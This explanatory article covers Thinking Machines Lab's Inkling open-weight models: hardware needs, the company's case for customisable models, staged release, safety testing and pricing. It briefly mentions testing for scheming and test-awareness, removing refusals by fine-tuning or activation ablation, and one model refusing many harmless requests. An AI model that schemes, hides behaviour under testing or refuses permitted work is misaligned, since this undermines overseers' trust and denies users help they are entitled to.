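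Part of this difference arises because changes to a model are harder to review than changes to code. A maintainer can usually read a code change, but fine-tuning may alter millions of weights at once, and nobody can review those line by line. Developers can still choose whether to publish their data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes both for its OLMo models.

The company says open weights make the choices behind a model "inspectable and revisable". "Revisable" is fair, but "inspectable" is only partly true. A researcher can test how Inkling behaves and study its internal calculations, but cannot trace a bias to the documents that caused it.

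### The machines needed to run it

A free licence is of limited use to someone who cannot run the model. PyTorch runs on almost any computer, but Inkling's 975 billion weights take up about 1.95 terabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's four-bit format, which averages 4.5 bits per weight, would reduce that to about 550 gigabytes. The stated requirement for the compressed version is 600 gigabytes, presumably because some parts stay at higher precision and the software needs working memory.

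| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory, compressed | Chips for the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 2 terabytes | 600 gigabytes | Four Nvidia B300s or eight H200s |
| Inkling-Small | 600 gigabytes | 180 gigabytes | One B300 or two H200s |
| Inkling 2 Mini | – | About 20 gigabytes | A good laptop |

Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the figures for the second model. An organisation without such chips can rent them. Hugging Face offered a ready-made setup for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, or almost $16,000 a month if it ran continuously.

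Unsloth, which makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, compressed Inkling much further, to a nominal one bit per weight. Hugging Face says in one place that this cuts memory use by 95% and in another that it makes the model 86% smaller. The 95% figure cannot be right for the whole model, because it would leave 98 gigabytes, and 975 billion weights need 122 gigabytes even at one bit each. An 86% reduction would leave about 270 gigabytes, which is plausible if Unsloth kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The compressed model retained only about 74% of the original's accuracy on one measure, so it is more a way to try Inkling on limited hardware than a replacement for it.

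### The argument for models that people can shape

Thinking Machines set out its reasons in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* in July 2026. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local, short-lived and scattered among the people doing the work. More intelligent planners would still face this problem, and the company thinks an AI model trained in one place and then frozen has the same problem. For example, a shopkeeper's sense of what to put in the window is not written down and changes from week to week.

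The company accepts that AI can advance without human help in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and everyone can see the rules. It thinks most work is different, so AI should go to where the knowledge is.

The company similarly argues that if a handful of labs decide AI's values and behaviour, each lab becomes "a locus of power to be captured". It sees a greater danger if AI does most valuable work by itself, because governments and companies that no longer depend on people's labour have less reason to care what people want. The company would prefer many models, developed in different places and with differing values.

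The company says users need to be able to change a model's weights because instructions in a prompt change its surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. A developer could make a model that a prompt could change deeply, but then anyone able to insert text into the prompt could change it too. If the owner's values are trained into the weights, a stranger's message has less effect on them.

Some evidence supports this. The company chose to demonstrate a model that never uses the letter "e" because prompting alone could not reliably produce one, and Mantic's forecasting model improved substantially with training. But much of an insurer's knowledge is in manuals and old files, which a general-purpose model can simply read. Hayek's argument applies best to knowledge that nobody has written down, which is also the hardest kind to turn into training examples.

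The argument also supports fine-tuning more strongly than it supports public weights. A company can let customers train a model that stays on the company's servers, and Thinking Machines Lab itself later wrote that this "captures most of the benefits of openness". The main added benefit of public weights is that the insurer keeps its copy whatever happens to the provider.

Inkling's training is slightly awkward for the company, which objects to labs training each new model on the output of the last because everyone ends up with the same inherited character. The company did not train Inkling on the output of an earlier Inkling, but it did train it on examples written by Kimi K2.5 and other open models before reinforcement learning began.

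### How staged access is supposed to work

The company explained its approach to releasing weights in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which appeared between the releases of Inkling-Small in July and Inkling 2 Small in November. It proposes to widen access gradually, so that people who defend against misuse can prepare. The possible stages are:

1. Trusted defenders send prompts to the model, and use it to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.
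2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it, for example to build software that detects attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its weights and internal calculations under controlled conditions.
4. The public uses it through a service that the company monitors.
5. The company publishes the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control than sending prompts but less than having the weights. They can change the model a great deal, which makes misuse easier, but the company can still monitor what they do and cut them off. It gives up that power once customers have the weights.

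The order of the stages is flexible, and the company doesn't promise that every model will reach the last one. At each point it intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It might hold a model back and release it a year later, once defences have improved. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because defenders learn too little from an outdated model.

The evidence for the first two models came from three kinds of test:

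- The company's own tests covered knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking, requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes. The last group used text, images and sound in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users and FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.
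- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests.

It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. None of the four organisations reported otherwise, but the company chose them, summarised their results and made the release decision.

Under this standard, small increases in danger can add up across the industry. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 50 on some scale, and each developer considers two extra points immaterial. The first releases a model at 52, the next compares its own with that one and releases at 54, and after ten releases the score is 70, although no single decision looked reckless. The company partly recognises the problem, and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the strongest available.

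Thinking Machines Lab has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty or what should stop a release. It promised a more detailed framework covering these points. Without one, outsiders can't tell in advance which result would lead it to keep a model closed. If the board terms shown to investors in 2025 are still in force, Murati can settle any disagreement about a release by herself, even though the company warns against central control.

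### What happened with Inkling 2 Small

The company published the original Inkling's weights on 15 July, the day it announced the model. It previewed Inkling-Small the same day but held back that model's weights for 15 days while it finished testing.

Thinking Machines Lab put more of the plan into practice with Inkling 2 Small. From 5 November, customers could chat with the model and fine-tune it on Tinker, but nobody outside the company could download it. The company said it intended to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside safety testing was complete.

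Customers could not download their own fine-tuned versions in the meantime. A LoRA download would have been useless anyway, because the small set of added weights does not work without the original model. An insurer that began training on 5 November was therefore tied to Tinker until the company published that model.

The weights seem to have been released by 28 November, 23 days after the launch, when Thinking Machines Lab listed the model on its website under the heading "Open weights, ready to tinker". The listing doesn't show whether the company met its target of releasing them the week after the launch.

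The episode shows how short the stages can be. The public was already fine-tuning the model before the outside testers had finished, and the company had announced the week of the release before it had their final results. The company did make the release conditional on finishing the tests, and its optimism was fairly safe because the model ranked below several Chinese open-weight rivals. Still, a week or so gives defenders very little time to find and repair weaknesses.

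Thinking Machines Lab skipped the delay for Inkling 2 Mini and published the weights on 20 November, the day of the announcement. It also released the research version with a variable number of loops, so that outside researchers could repeat the lab's work on whether people can still follow such a model's reasoning. Having the research version too is more useful to safety researchers than having only a finished product.

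### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to publishing weights is that it is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can switch the model off if it runs only on the company's own servers, but once people have downloaded the weights, the company can only ask them to stop using it. Someone unconnected with Thinking Machines has already put a copy of Inkling on Hugging Face, titled *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*. The licence permits this, and the copy would presumably survive if Thinking Machines deleted the original.

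Inkling's safeguards are also easy to remove, though its refusals did fairly well in tests. On FORTRESS, which uses adversarial requests for dangerous help, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 54.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. It also answered harmless requests much more readily than Claude Fable 5, scoring 95.9% against 55.1%. But a hostile user with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and the same tools that let an insurer customise Inkling make this cheaper. The company suggests adding a separate filter to catch harmful requests, which helps honest businesses, but an attacker would leave it out.

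Thinking Machines accepts both points. It wrote that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model, and it responds to the problem in several ways.

The company's most direct answer was to remove the refusals itself and test the altered models. They gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what other open-weight models already give. Losing the safeguard matters much less if the model lacks the dangerous ability. This is the right test to run, but it can only show what one team managed to get out of the model before release. Attackers can keep trying for years, using the same weights with better training methods and tools.

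The company also hopes to keep dangerous knowledge out of its models by leaving it out of the training data. In biology, much of what an attacker would need consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, and a model learns these from particular documents. The company cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which filtered such documents out of the pretraining data. The resulting models did worse than unfiltered ones on tests of dangerous knowledge and about as well on everything else. The company says it is an open question whether this approach will work, since a capable model might work out the missing facts.

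Filtering looks much harder for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program and repairing it require nearly the same skill. The company is training its models heavily on software. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in April 2026, and asks, without claiming to know, whether society would be safer if everybody had a model like that.

Finally, it argues that openness makes AI safer. Researchers discovered how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. For example, they found that they could switch off a model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activations. Nobody outside a lab could have done this with a closed model.

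These answers are convincing for the models released so far, because an attacker could already download a model that is as good or better. They would be much less convincing for a model that led the field, which the company says it wants to build.

### Chintala's views

Chintala's fullest public comments on open models date from 2024, when he was still at Meta. On the Latent Space podcast, he said the greatest benefit of open source was wide distribution. He gave the example of a student in India who might not understand the licence but could get the software and do something transformative with it. He had been such a student himself, and he cared more about access than about whether a release met a strict definition of openness. By that measure, Inkling 2 Mini is a better release than the original Inkling, because students could not run the original at home.

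He also said open models have a disadvantage. A company with a closed model sees how people use it and can train on what it learns, but people run an open model in thousands of separate places, and nobody collects their reactions to improve the next version. PyTorch avoided this problem because its users reported faults in public.

Chintala doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about Inkling's licence or the staged releases since becoming CTO. Neither of the company's essays on openness mentions him.

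### Free weights and paid training

The company gives away its models and charges for customising and running them. When Inkling launched, Axios reported that the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Free weights attract developers who might not otherwise try an unfamiliar model, and some of them will want to fine-tune it without managing a cluster.

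TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Tinker's prices for that model. Per million tokens, the company charges $0.30 for reading text, $0.03 for rereading text it has recently processed, $1.00 for generating text and $1.50 for training. (Training costs twice as much for very long texts.)

Suppose the insurer uses reinforcement learning on its ten thousand claims of 1,000 tokens each, and the model makes eight attempts at each claim, writing 500 tokens every time. If the seven repeat readings of each claim get the lower rate, the bill is:

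| Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each claim once | 10 million | $3.00 |
| Rereading it seven times | 70 million | $2.10 |
| Writing 80,000 attempts | 40 million | $40.00 |
| Training on claims and attempts | 120 million | $180.00 |
| Total | | $225.10 |

Using the finished model to decide ten thousand new claims would cost about $8 at the same prices. One training run therefore brings in as much revenue as deciding about 280,000 claims, which helps explain why a company might give away the weights and sell the training.

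That is still little money. The company would have to sell more than four million such runs to take in $1 billion, and its agreement with Nvidia commits it to tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Larger customers would spend far more than this insurer, but the company would need many of them.

The licence also limits what the company can charge. Other providers already sell access to Inkling and owe the company nothing. A rival could offer fine-tuning too, so Tinker has to be cheaper, easier to use or more reliable. Tinker also offers other developers' models, which protects the company somewhat because it still earns something when a customer prefers one of those, such as Kimi.

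The company also sells ordinary use of its models. Artificial Analysis lists its prices for Inkling 2 Mini as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. OpenRouter's *Inkling Small* lists a free version of that model for software that uses it to carry out tasks. In exchange, the company may log prompts and outputs and, after separating them from users' accounts, use them to improve its models and products. This gives the company some of the feedback that Chintala thought open models lacked. Under the terms, however, users should not upload confidential or personal information, so the insurer could not use the free version for its claims.
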